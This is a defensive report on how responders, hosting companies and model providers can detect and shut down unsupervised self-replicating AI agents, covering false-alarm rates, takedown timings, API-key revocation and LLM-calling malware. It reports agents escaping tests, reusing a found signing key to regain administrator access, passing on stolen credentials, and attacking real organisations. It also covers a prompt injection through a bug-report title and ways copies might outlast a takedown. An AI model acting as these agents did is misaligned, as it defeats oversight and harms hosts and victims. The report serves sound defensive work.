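OpenAI and Anthropic also had an easier job than most responders would. The agents ran on the developers' own systems, so the developers had a record of what each agent did, could search it months later, and could stop an agent by ending the test or training run. With a stray copy of BobClaw, nobody has all the records, because the host has the traffic, the model provider has the prompts, and any victim has its own logs. A stray copy may be easier to catch in one respect, because it has to keep calling a model and using a server for as long as it exists, whereas the agent in the Medicare portal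 finished in about an hour.

### Why most alarms would be wrong

Suppose that somebody does build a test for unsupervised replicators and runs it on every server that calls a language model. Say that there are 1,000,000 such servers and that 100 of them run unsupervised replicators. The test catches 95% of the replicators and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the other servers. (All these figures are invented.)

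That sounds like a good test, but it raises 95 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, because 0.5% of 999,900 servers is still a lot of servers. The chance that any one alarm is right is

95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%.

A host that took down every flagged server would remove 95 replicators and 5,000 programs belonging to innocent customers. Replicators are so rare in the example that even a small error rate among the other programs produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

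A second check helps a great deal. Suppose that it keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones:

| | Replicators | Other servers | Share that are replicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All servers | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first test | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Also flagged by the second check | about 86 | about 50 | 63% |

With 136 servers left, people can investigate each one by hand, but the two checks together miss about 14 of the 100 replicators.

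The calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, so an innocent server flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent server to be flagged by the second. Independence is hard to achieve in practice. If the first check looks for regular calls to a model provider and the second looks for the OpenClaw software, a law-abiding OpenClaw user will probably be flagged by both. If the second check let through 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, only 8% of the remaining alarms would be right. A better second check would use a different kind of information, such as whether the customer answers the phone.

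The result also depends on how common replicators are, which nobody knows in advance. If the million servers included 10 replicators instead of 100, about 15% of the servers flagged by the same two checks would be replicators.

Anthropic used two-stage screening in the wider search it ran after finding the fourth incident. The first stage checked about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again, seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious. If the second stage had wrongly kept one in a thousand of the flagged transcripts, people would have had about 9,200 to read. Finding all the known incidents again is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones the two stages may have missed.

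False alarms can also hinder the response. When Hugging Face began to analyse the attack on its systems, it sent the attackers' commands to commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also meant that the stolen credentials in the log did not leave the company. It now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

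### Identifiers for agents

Many of the false alarms would come from agents that have a responsible owner. A host could clear those much faster if every agent carried an identifier, a code that it shows to the services it uses and that can be traced to a person or company answerable for it. A model provider could issue the identifier along with the API key, or a public registry could issue it, as governments issue car number plates. A digital signature would make identifiers hard to forge.

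An unsupervised agent may well have no identifier, however. Anyone can run a version of OpenClaw that leaves the identifier out. An agent that runs its own model has no provider to issue one. And if one agent sets up another, there may be no person to register the new copy, even if the system requires registration.

A copy could also carry a misleading identifier. The second BobClaw might inherit the first one's identifier along with its files, so that both point to Alice. That would still be useful, since Alice is the right person to call. Stolen identifiers are worse. OpenAI recounts that during the Hugging Face attack, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and passed them on to other agents. Anyone who traced those credentials would have reached 14 users who had nothing to do with the attack. Many of OpenAI's agents also shared a single Artifactory credential by design,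 which made it impossible to tell from the credential which agent did what. OpenAI removed that credential from new research workloads after the July outage.

Identifiers are therefore more useful for confirming that an agent is legitimate than for finding agents that are not. A missing identifier would be suspicious only if nearly all legitimate agents had one, which would require broad agreement among providers, hosts and developers of agent frameworks. Egg Syntax expects that telling acceptable agents from unacceptable ones may become very difficult, and hopes the organisations already working on this will include self-replicating agents in their plans.

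### From suspicion to confirmation

The easiest way to check a suspicious server is to contact the account holder. If they have forgotten about a copy, one message may settle the matter. No reply within a day or two is only weak evidence that the agent is unsupervised. OpenAI's email about Medicare went unread for almost 36 hours at an agency with a round-the-clock cybersecurity team.

An answer by email doesn't prove much either, because people often use these agents to handle email, and an agent can open an account of its own. To publish its package on PyPI, Claude Mythos 5 found a free email service, registered an address and used it to create an account, all without human involvement. It had first tried to get a phone number but failed, even after several attempts to obtain money to pay for one. So for now a host would do better to telephone, or to ask for proof from the person whose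 card pays the bill.

Some account holders who say they never installed an agent may be telling the truth. Early in 2026, an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. According to Krebs on Security, an automated Claude session that sorted the reports processed the instruction, and the attacker went on to get a malicious package into an official Cline release. Thousands of machines ended up with an OpenClaw agent that their owners had not agreed to. In such cases, the host is dealing with a victim who needs help and can usually remove the agent.

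If someone claims the agent, the host should ask them to stop it. Supervision requires someone who can stop the agent, and people sometimes discover only in an emergency that they can't. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, could not stop her OpenClaw agent from her phone while it was deleting her email in bulk, so she had to run to the computer it was on. An owner who has lost the password to the rented server holding a copy would not have that option. If the owner says the agent is off but its calls to the model provider continue, either the owner has stopped the wrong copy or the agent is out of their control.

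If investigating the account holder doesn't help, responders can look for whoever is responsible for the API key, the payments or the first copy. Even if a person set up the first copy, later ones may not have owners. Several copies may trace back to the same person, who may not know about any of them.

Responders can show that two agents are copies of each other by comparing their identity files. Exact copies of a file have the same hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. But changing even one character changes the hash, so if the agents edit their own files, responders have to compare the text passage by passage. They should ignore text that comes with OpenClaw, since thousands of unrelated agents share it. A shared memory of a particular conversation is much stronger evidence, because two agents are unlikely to have acquired it separately. The daily logs may also show where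 a copy came from and which other machines it has interacted with.

OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed their connection in much the same way. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had stolen them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. Any one of these matches could have had another explanation, but all three together were hard to explain any other way. Neither company could have confirmed the connection alone, so hosts, providers and victims need a way to exchange such details quickly.

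Responders should be careful with what an agent says about itself. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked real organisations because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had written in its reasoning. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards treating the organisations as simulated, despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Responders should be at least as cautious when an agent says it has an owner who approves of its work. They should also be cautious with logs that the agent can edit, which is why Guan and colleagues inspected the machines directly when they tested their worm.

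A hasty shutdown can destroy the evidence that all of this depends on. Deleting a rented server usually deletes its identity files and logs, which are the best clues to where the other copies are. A host can avoid this by first cutting the server off from the network, which stops the agent from calling a provider or spreading, and then copying the server's disk and memory. OpenAI did something similar on 20 July, when it had the files in the outside account preserved before removing them from public view. Those files included the credentials that linked the two investigations.

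The saved copy needs protection too, because it may contain passwords and API keys that still work. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used it to give themselves administrator access again. Responders should revoke any credentials they find and store the evidence where no agent can read it.

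## Getting the server shut down by its host

The host can stop an agent more directly than anyone else, because it controls both the machine and its network connection. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, Egg Syntax expects a takedown by the host to work as long as the agent is visible on the open web and uses a typical hosting company. Hosts have been removing phishing pages and malware for years, so responders can use an existing procedure and look up how long it usually takes.

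The full procedure has eight steps, and the responder carries out the first three:

1. Tie the activity to an internet address and an exact time.
2. Find the company responsible for that address, including any reseller.
3. Send evidence to its abuse desk, the staff who handle complaints.
4. The host checks that the server is on its network and that the evidence holds up.
5. The host cuts the server off from the network and saves a copy of its disk and memory.
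6. The host suspends the server, and then the whole account.
7. The host revokes the credentials stored on the server, or alerts the companies that issued them.
8. The host looks for other servers opened by the same customer.

### Finding the right company

A victim can find the agent's internet address in the logs of the machine the agent tried to enter. A model provider can see the address on every call the agent makes to its model. Public registries list the company that holds each address and where to send complaints. Cloud companies reassign addresses from one customer to another, so a complaint without an exact time and time zone may point to the wrong server.

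The company listed in the registry often can't act itself. It may rent servers in bulk to a reseller, and then only the reseller knows who the customer is. The address may also belong to a content delivery network, which relays traffic for servers that other companies host. Akamai, which runs both such a network and a hosting business, warns in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that blocking content on its network doesn't remove the content from the server it came from. The responder then has to ask for that server's address and start again.

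Misdirected reports are very common. Worldstream's *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026) covers a Dutch company that rents out servers. It received 8,265 notices in 2025 and acted on 1,642 of them. These are its reasons for not acting on the other 6,623:

| Reason | Share of notices without action |
|---|---|
| Not on Worldstream's network | 34.6% |
| Too little information to identify the content or service | 25.9% |
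| Too little evidence that anything was illegal | 19.8% |
| Already removed or offline | 16.7% |
| Not illegal and not against the rules | 3.0% |

The first three reasons make up 80% of the total, and better reports might have avoided many of them. Worldstream took no action on 77% of notices about network abuse, the category that covers attacks, scanning and malware. A notice about an agent that breaks into other machines would fall into that category.

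Some reports never reach a person. The malware-tracking project abuse.ch began sending automatic reports to hosts in 2018. According to its *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018), many bounced because the mailbox was full or didn't exist, and spam filters blocked others because they contained the malware links being reported. Some hosts accepted email only from their own customers.

The responder should also describe the problem in terms that an abuse desk already uses. Worldstream sorts notices into categories such as network abuse, spam and copyright. Hostinger's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a similar report from a Lithuanian host, lists botnets, fraud, malware, phishing, scams and spam. Neither host has a category for an AI agent with nobody in charge. If the agent has been guessing passwords, the responder should start with the login attempts, their times and the relevant log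 lines. The responder can then explain that an agent is responsible and ask the host to save the evidence.

### Why the account matters more than the server

Most hosts cannot look inside a customer's server to check whether an agent is there. Worldstream has physical access to its machines but no routine access to what customers run on them. OVHcloud, Europe's largest hosting company, cannot see its customers' data or remove selected parts of it, according to *OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency (hosting intermediary)*. Such a host can confirm from outside that a server is attacking other machines, but it cannot remove only the agent, so it has to cut off the whole server or leave it alone.

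The host should save the evidence before it suspends anything. It can usually copy a virtual server's disk and memory while the server is running, but turning off a rented physical machine erases its memory. Responders should not assume that a host will save evidence without being asked. Worldstream mentions preserving information only in connection with child sexual abuse material, and *Digital Services Act*, the German host Hetzner's description of how it handles abuse, does not mention it.

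Suspending one server achieves little if the account stays open, because the agent loses only a cheap server that it can replace. BobClaw rented its second server with Alice's login details and could use them to rent a third within minutes. The host would then have to receive and verify another report.

Something similar happens with other kinds of abuse. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked malicious PDF files for 13 months. Abuse of the average hosting service continued for about nine months, longer than the individual files stayed up, because attackers kept uploading new ones. Removing files one at a time didn't keep the attackers out, though the study doesn't show whether they used the same accounts each time.

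The stored credentials that can open new servers are the most urgent to revoke. The host can immediately revoke those it issued, but it has to ask the model provider to cancel an API key and the email company to lock a mailbox. It can then search its records for other accounts with the same payment card, phone number or login key. It should also pass those details to other hosts, because its search covers only its own customers.

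### Three kinds of server

The right response depends on how the agent came to be on the server:

| | The agent rented it | An owner rented it and lost track of it | The agent broke into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the host's message | Possibly the agent itself | The owner, who may be slow to reply | The owner, who may not know about the agent |
| First step | Cut the server off, then ask questions | Telephone the owner, and cut the server off if it is doing harm | Warn the owner, and cut the server off if it is doing harm |
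| What to suspend | The whole account | The copy's server and any login details the agent holds | The affected server only, for as short a time as possible |
| What comes next | Search for linked accounts | Ask the owner what else the agent can log in to | Rebuild the server, close the hole and change the passwords |

Hosts designed their usual procedures for human customers. Hetzner, for example, tells the customer about the complaint, asks them to fix the problem and explain what they did, and sets a deadline. If the customer doesn't respond, Hetzner sends a reminder. After the deadline passes and an employee checks the server, Hetzner may block the server's IP address until the customer fixes the problem or sends an explanation.

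That is fair to Alice and to a business whose server has been hacked. But if the agent rented the server, it may read the message itself and learn from the deadline how long it has to move. Akamai also lets customers contest a notice and, for many kinds of abuse, can restrict the connection automatically if they don't answer. These rules could favor an agent that checks its email every half hour over a person who is on holiday.

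If a host suspects that its customer is the agent itself, it should cut the server's connection before questioning the customer. A block like Hetzner's is suitable because it erases nothing and the host can lift it later. Even an agent that has its model weights on the server, and so could keep running, couldn't reach anyone with all network traffic blocked.

The host often won't know at first which kind of server it has, but the account's history provides some clues. If someone opened the account last night and rented a single server that began attacking other machines within the hour, the agent may be the customer. If the account has hosted a shop's website for six years and its server suddenly starts behaving strangely, somebody has probably broken in. A new server on an old account is harder to judge, because either the owner's agent or someone with stolen login details could have rented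 it.

Victims can be slow to fix a problem they don't know about. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) studied web addresses that still pointed to cloud services their owners had abandoned, which let attackers take over the addresses. Owners fixed many of the takeovers within 15 days, but more than a third lasted over 65 days, and some lasted over a year. So a host that has warned a victim should also follow up.

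### What a host can do without a court

A host doesn't need a court order to suspend a customer who breaks its terms of service. Hetzner bases its blocks partly on its own terms, and Akamai cited its terms for the actions it took in response to notices in the first half of 2025. Worldstream recorded nearly all its actions as responses to illegality, but no authority ordered it to remove anything that year, and it made all 1,642 decisions itself.

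The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires these companies to publish their figures, also gives hosts a reason to act. A host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it can lose this protection if it finds out and does not act promptly.

An agent that pays for its server and harms nobody probably isn't breaking any law, and the host may not want to lose a paying customer because of a stranger's email. Many hosting contracts let the company end the service anyway, but the host has to be willing to do so. The responder's best argument may be that the account holder's details are false or the payment card is stolen, since either would normally break the terms. Forcing an unwilling host to act is a matter for courts and regulators.

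### How long hosts take

Several hosts publish response times under the DSA, including one more infrastructure company in Dataweb Global's *DSA Transparency Report 2024*:

| Host | Period | Notices | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataweb Global | February–December 2024 | about 31,700 | Median 6 to 12 hours, depending on the category |
| Hostinger | February 2024–February 2025 | 82,291 | Median 1 day |
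| Worldstream | 2025 | 8,265 | Median 48 hours |
| Akamai | January–June 2025 | about 14,000 | Average 5 days |

The hosts measured these times themselves, and "acting" doesn't always mean switching a server off. Akamai's figure is also an average, which a few very slow cases can raise far above the median. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) gives an example from phishing addresses ending in .ir, Iran's country code. At least half came down within five minutes of appearing on a blocklist, so the median was zero, but the average was about four hours because a few stayed up for as long as 21 days.

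Hosts' workload helps explain the delays, and a report about an unsupervised agent would join the same queue as other reports. Hostinger's staff handled an average of 225 notices a day without automatic processing. OVHcloud received about 3.3 million reports in ten and a half months of 2024, or more than 10,000 a day. Only 28% of them concerned content covered by the DSA.

Outside measurements show more of the slow cases. In 2018, abuse.ch measured how long malware stayed online after being reported. Across 38,924 of its reports, the average was 3 days and 2½ hours. Only 16% of the more than 600 hosts averaged under six hours, and the slowest averaged nearly 20 days. Even these figures understate the delays, because they leave out malware that was still online, some of it after more than three months.

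By January 2019, the average had risen to 8 days and 10 hours (abuse.ch, 2019). Part of the increase may have come from old cases that entered the average only when they ended. Three large Chinese networks averaged more than a month. All these figures are more than seven years old, so they are better evidence that very slow cases exist than of how any particular host performs today.

Most reports eventually lead to a removal. According to abuse.ch's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, people have shared about 3.8 million malware sites through the project, and it has helped take down more than 3 million.

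Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks online abuse, counts the servers that criminals use to control networks of hijacked machines. Its *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) reports 1,017 new control servers at the American host DigitalOcean between January and June 2026, and lists 77 as active. That is 5.6 new servers a day, so if the number of active servers had been steady, a typical one would have lasted about two weeks. The same calculation gives one week for the German host Contabo, which had 374 new servers and 14 active. These estimates are rough because the active counts at both hosts had fallen sharply since the previous half-year.

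Most takedowns that follow a report seem to happen within the first day. *Evaluating the effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (2021) followed phishing pages that people had reported publicly and found that 39% were still online after a day and 31% after a week. Since waiting another week is unlikely to help much, a responder who has heard nothing after a day should telephone the host or contact the company that supplies its network connection.

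### One server from report to suspension

Suppose a copy of BobClaw has rented a server from a host with Worldstream's response times and is using it to guess passwords at a dental practice. The practice's IT contractor notices the guessing at 9 a.m. on Monday.

| Step | Time needed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Find the host and send the report | 1 hour | Monday, 10 a.m. |
| The report waits until someone at the abuse desk reads and checks it | 24 hours | Tuesday, 10 a.m. |
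| The customer gets a chance to respond | 24 hours | Wednesday, 10 a.m. |
| Save the disk and memory, then suspend the server and account | 1 hour | Wednesday, 11 a.m. |

The first and last hours are guesses. The 48 hours in between are Worldstream's median time to act on a notice. Worldstream doesn't say how much of that time it spends waiting for customers, but its median response time was 24 hours for authorities' information requests, which don't require a customer to fix anything. An even split between the abuse desk and the customer is therefore plausible.

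Waiting takes up 48 of the 50 hours. If each copy sets up one more copy a day, there will be about four copies by Wednesday morning. The agent may also have received the host's message on Tuesday, a day before the suspension.

The host could save the second 24 hours by cutting the server off as soon as it has checked the evidence. The agent would then go offline late on Tuesday morning. The first wait is harder to reduce, but it helps if the abuse desk already trusts the sender. Worldstream's median was 24 hours for notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that the EU recognises as reliable reporters of illegal content, but it received only seven such notices, so this is weak evidence. The DSA requires online platforms, but not hosts, to give these notices priority. Point de Contact, a French organisation that reports illegal content, wants the requirement to cover hosts too, according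 to INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report*.

A host can also detect the attack without a report. Hetzner automatically checks information about its customers' traffic for signs of scanning and attempts to overload other machines. Hostinger took 6,875 actions on its own initiative in one year, while Worldstream took none in 2025.

Many cases would take longer than this one. If the contractor reports to the wrong company, they may not find out for a day or two, and then they have to start waiting again.

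### Innocent customers and hosts abroad

Faster suspensions would also affect more innocent customers. A security company may use an agent to test a client's defences with permission, but from outside the test looks like an attack. If the agent shares a server with the company's website and email, a suspension takes those down too.

Nobody knows how often hosts make this mistake. Worldstream lets customers appeal but did not keep reliable counts of appeals or reversals in 2025, and it plans to publish them for 2026. Without such counts, a low number of known errors does not show that errors are rare.

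The harm from a mistake depends on what the host does to the server. In the invented screening example, 136 servers were left after two checks, and about 50 belonged to innocent customers. If the host cuts off all 136 for a day while it phones the account holders, the innocent customers lose a day of service. That can be expensive for a business, but deleting the servers could destroy its data for good. The host should therefore start with a measure it can reverse, tell the customer why it acted, and have a person available to answer the phone, who must also check each caller's identity.

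When the host is in another country, a responder can still send a report, and a cooperative host can act under its own terms of service. Time zones and languages may add delay. Several Chinese hosts have improved, so the old figures for China are not a good reason to avoid reporting to them. Arnold (2026), in *Botnet Spotlight*, reports that the number of live control servers fell by 76% at Huawei, 54% at Tencent and 46% at Alibaba in the second half of 2025. A host's location is also a poor guide to its willingness to act. Arnold judges that most of the remaining bulletproof hosts have their machines in Western countries.

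### Is the host a single point of failure?

Some people on AI safety forums argue that an agent running only on Amazon's cloud or a similar service is not much of a threat, because the company can turn it off whenever it wants. They think a dangerous agent would need backups on ordinary people's computers, or humans willing to help it.

The argument is right about one copy, or any number of copies in one account. It also works if the agent commits crimes, since hosts already have procedures and legal reasons to deal with those. Others in the same discussions reply that a host will take an unpaid bill much more seriously than a claim that a paying customer is a rogue AI. That seems right for a harmless agent, so somebody would have to persuade the host to shut it down. A large cloud company might agree in order to avoid bad publicity.

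The argument is much weaker when the copies are with different hosts. Palisade's test chain ran on servers in four countries, all of them rented. Suppose that five copies run at five unrelated hosts, and that each host removes its copy as quickly as the phishing pages reported on Twitter disappeared. The chance that all five are gone after a day is

0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61 ≈ 8%,

and after a week it is still only 16% (0.69 multiplied by itself five times). Agents are not phishing pages, and the five hosts would not act entirely independently if the same responder were pressing all of them. But one slow host is enough to leave a copy running, and that copy can replace the others.

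Pressure on some hosts also tends to move abuse to others. Arnold expects the recent improvements to shift control servers to companies that handle complaints badly, without lastingly reducing the number of servers. Agents could end up at the same companies, either because they choose a new host after a suspension or because only the copies at slow hosts survive. However, API-dependent copies at different hosts may all be calling the same model provider, which could stop all of them at once.

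## Cutting off the agent's access to a language model

A model provider can stop any copy of the agent that calls its models, whatever server the copy runs on, while a hosting company can stop only the copies on its own servers. An agent that depends on the provider's API can do nothing more once the provider refuses its calls.

Copies are also likely to share an API key or an account. BobClaw had access to Alice's key, and the easiest way to get a second copy working was to give it the same one. In a hypothetical case, 100 copies are running on 40 hosts. Of these copies, 70 use Alice's key, 20 share a key from one other account, and 10 each have their own. Revoking Alice's key would stop 70 copies within minutes. Removing them through their hosts could take dozens of reports, and some hosts would not answer for days.

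An agent that has lost its only key can't work out how to get another, because that requires inference. It resumes only if someone set up an alternative beforehand, such as a second provider in the framework's settings, or if a person or a working copy gives it a new key. But its files stay on the server, and OpenClaw's heartbeat keeps trying to reach the model every half hour, so someone still has to remove the suspended copies after the key is revoked.

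### What a provider can do

The provider first has to recognise the agent's calls among those of its other customers. *Personality Self-Replicators* advises providers to plan ahead for this, for example with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that catches OpenClaw agents. A model can recognise OpenClaw's files when it reads them, but it sees only one conversation at a time, so it can't tell that 40 other servers sent the same files that morning. Most OpenClaw users are legitimate, so a filter that stopped all of them would produce the many false alarms described earlier.

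The provider can see patterns across many calls. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy the reasoning ability of Google's Gemini model. Google's systems recognised the campaign while it was under way. The identity files that an agent's copies send repeatedly should be at least as easy to recognise, although a small population of copies would make far fewer calls.

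Next, the provider looks for other accounts that belong to the same population by comparing identity files, payment details and the addresses that the calls come from. It should save those addresses before revoking any access, because they are the best available record of where the copies are running, and responders can use each one to identify which host to contact.

The provider can then revoke the keys, preferably all at once, so that no copy that still has access can pass a new key to the others. Whether to ban the account as well depends on who opened it. If the agent did, a ban stops it from creating more keys there. If the account is Alice's, the provider should call her and give her a new key instead.

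The last step is to warn other providers, ideally before the keys stop working. Another company could search its own traffic for a distinctive passage from the identity files, but the passage may contain private information about whoever set up the first copy. Providers would need to agree in advance on what they can share.

A provider can also train its models to refuse harmful requests. This works on every account, without anyone having to identify the agent. In Palisade's replication tests, GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time when told to break into a server and install a model. But those instructions were openly about hacking, and a model has no reason to refuse when a copy of the agent is using it to answer email.

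### What Google has reported

Google has published three reports since November 2025 on how it deals with people who misuse Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes hackers working for North Korea, Iran and China who used Gemini to research targets and write code. Google disabled their accounts and used what it learned to improve its filters and the model.

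A provider can learn a lot from the text it receives. In one of these cases, an Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used these details to disrupt the rest of the group's campaign. An agent's calls to a model could be just as revealing, since they include its memory and the results of the commands it runs.

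The reports are less useful for judging how well bans work, because Google doesn't say how many accounts it disabled, how long they had been active, or how many of the same people came back. In May 2026 it described groups that were registering accounts automatically and pooling them, partly to protect their work from bans.

### Blocks on agent frameworks

Providers have also blocked whole agent frameworks for commercial reasons. In January 2026, Anthropic stopped outside programs from using its flat-rate subscriptions by posing as Claude Code, its own coding agent. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee said these programs created unusual traffic and made problems harder to diagnose. Developers suspected that cost was the simpler explanation. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage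 by third party harnesses* notes that an agent running in a loop overnight can use far more computing than a flat rate is meant to cover.

The block showed that a provider can recognise a framework even when it imitates an official program. It also led Anthropic to ban some customers by mistake, and it later lifted those bans. OpenCode, one of the blocked frameworks, quickly released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions instead.

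Other companies took different approaches. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a timeline on a personal website, records that in mid-February Google restricted, without warning, the accounts of subscribers who used Gemini through OpenClaw. The same month, OpenAI formally opened its subscriptions to several outside frameworks. OpenAI would probably be less willing to serve a self-replicating agent than a popular coding tool, but somebody would have to tell it which accounts to refuse.

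Anthropic's next block named OpenClaw specifically. From 4 April, subscribers had to pay separately for each use of it, according to a company email that a user posted on Hacker News. This made OpenClaw more expensive but did not cut it off. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* put the new cost at $25 to $50 a day for heavy use and described that as unacceptable.

Anthropic used these blocks to enforce its rules about subscription logins, and it left open the ordinary way to connect an agent, which is a billed API key. An unsupervised agent with a paid-up API key would have kept working through all of the blocks, so none of them tested cutting off such an agent.

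### Malware that calls a language model

The closest real cases are malicious programs that call a language model while they run. Like an API-dependent agent on an unsupervised server, they need a provider to run the model for them and have to carry their own credentials for access to it.

*LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, describes a search for malware that uses language models. Each provider's API keys have a recognisable format, so the researchers looked for text in those formats in a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious programs. They also searched for prompts written into the programs and used a language model to judge whether each prompt looked malicious.

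The key search found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* notes that most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake. The researchers narrowed the list by looking for programs with several keys, since malware may carry spares. They found MalTerminal, which calls GPT-4 and may be the earliest malware of this kind. According to Red Hot Cyber's *First malware with integrated GPT-4 discovered*, nobody has shown that criminals used it widely, and it may have been a demonstration.

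Four other programs differ in how they get access to a model:

| Program | What it does | Model | Access | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks the model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software misses it | Gemini | A key written into the program | In testing |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Asks the model for commands that collect documents | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, through Hugging Face | Probably stolen keys | Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine |
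| PROMPTSPY | Asks the model how to operate an infected Android phone | Gemini | A key that its operators can replace remotely | Google found no copies in its app store |
| PROMPTLOCK | Asks the model for code that steals and encrypts files | gpt-oss-20b | Runs the model itself | Proof of concept |

PROMPTFLUX is the most like a self-replicating agent, because it tries to copy itself to USB sticks and shared network folders. One version asked Gemini every hour to rewrite all its code, and each new version contained the same API key, so all its descendants would have depended on a key that Google could revoke. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX, but the program could not yet break into anyone's computer, so it had not caused an outbreak.

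PROMPTSTEAL would have been a better test because it was in live use. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified it in June 2025, but it called a model through Hugging Face, so only Hugging Face could revoke the keys. Google did not say in its report whether Hugging Face did so. Providers need a quick way to warn each other in cases like this.

The claim that revoking keys disables such malware is therefore mostly an inference from how the malware works. The inference is sound for PROMPTSTEAL, which has to get its commands from the model. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* likewise describes built-in keys as a weakness if a provider revokes them. An agent should be even more vulnerable, since it needs the model to choose every action, whereas PROMPTFLUX needs it only to create a new disguise.

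PROMPTSPY is designed so that its operators can send it a new Gemini key after Google revokes the old one, according to the May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. An unsupervised agent has no operator to do this, but another copy of the agent could send it a new key, which is a further reason to revoke all the keys at the same time. PROMPTLOCK has no key to revoke because it runs an open-weight model locally.

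SentinelLABS' method of searching VirusTotal would probably miss an OpenClaw agent's key, because OpenClaw keeps it in a settings file on the server. But a host that saves the disk of one suspended server will usually find the key there, and the model provider can then look up every other server that uses it.

### Stolen keys and resold access

An agent may be using someone else's key. Developers often leave keys where others can find them, as the 6,000 keys on VirusTotal show. Google Threat Intelligence Group also reports a black market in keys stolen from badly secured AI tools, with the keys' owners paying for the buyers' calls. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects software to many model providers, and may have exposed its users' keys.

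The owner of a stolen key is a victim and may depend on the key. If a shop's chatbot uses the same key as 30 copies of an agent, revoking the key stops the chatbot too. The provider should still revoke it if the copies are causing harm, but it can call the shop first and help it switch to a new key. The provider should not ban the shop's account. The shop also needs to find out how the key leaked, or the agent may soon have the new one.

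Sometimes there is no stolen key to trace. QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords, uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. To the provider, this looks like a customer using their own software on their own machine, and only the unusual requests could reveal the program.

An agent may also reach a model through a reseller, which buys access from several providers and sells it on. The agent's calls then reach the provider mixed in with those of the reseller's other customers, so banning the reseller would cut off those customers too. A legitimate reseller knows its customers and can close the agent's account when asked. A reseller that pools stolen or fraudulent accounts won't help, and banning one of those accounts removes only a small part of its supply. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that providers study the network addresses such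 services use, so that they can act against the whole service.

Some of these services depend on the big providers more than their operators admit. Xanthorox, a toolkit for criminals, was advertised as a private AI running on its own machines. Google's investigators found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and disabled every account and project they could link to it. An agent that appears to have found an independent supplier may therefore still depend on a company willing to cut it off.

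### Moving to another model

An agent cut off by one provider may be able to switch to another, since OpenClaw works with many models. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives this as the main reason why blocking by providers is only partly effective. If the agent disguised its calls, the next provider would also find it harder to recognise.

An agent that moves to a different model may not be the same agent. Researchers tested a related question in an experiment they posted online in April 2026. They used "Awakened", a persona text shared among Reddit users that tells a chatbot it exists to "become" and not to serve. They trained GPT-4o on 224 conversations until it favoured this persona, then asked the persona what a successor should preserve. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help turn the answers into 50 new conversations, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o and a different model, Llama 3.3 70B,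 on them.

In the first of two measurements, the researchers asked each model to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2, without showing it the persona's text beforehand. On average, the original GPT-4o rated the Awakened persona 1.08 points below the other six, and the newly trained copy rated it 1.38 points above them. Llama's rating barely changed, from 0.25 points above the others to 0.42 above.

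In the second test, the original persona had to pick out its own answers from pairs in which the other answer came from a copy. It chose correctly in 58% of 50 trials against the new GPT-4o and 52% against Llama, where guessing would give 50%. With so few trials, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Both copies were also given the persona's text. When the new GPT-4o answered without it, the original chose correctly 98% of the time.

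An ordinary GPT-4o, given only the persona's text and no further training, fooled the original in 39 of 50 trials. This result matters more for OpenClaw agents than the headline finding, because much of the likeness evidently came from the text, and OpenClaw agents keep their identity in text files that they can take anywhere.

But nothing in the experiment replicated on its own. The researchers supplied the accounts, the training and the helper, and they compared how the models talked rather than what they could do. A copy of BobClaw on a weaker model might sound exactly like BobClaw and still fail to rent a server. The experiment used only one persona, chosen partly because it talks so much about its own identity.

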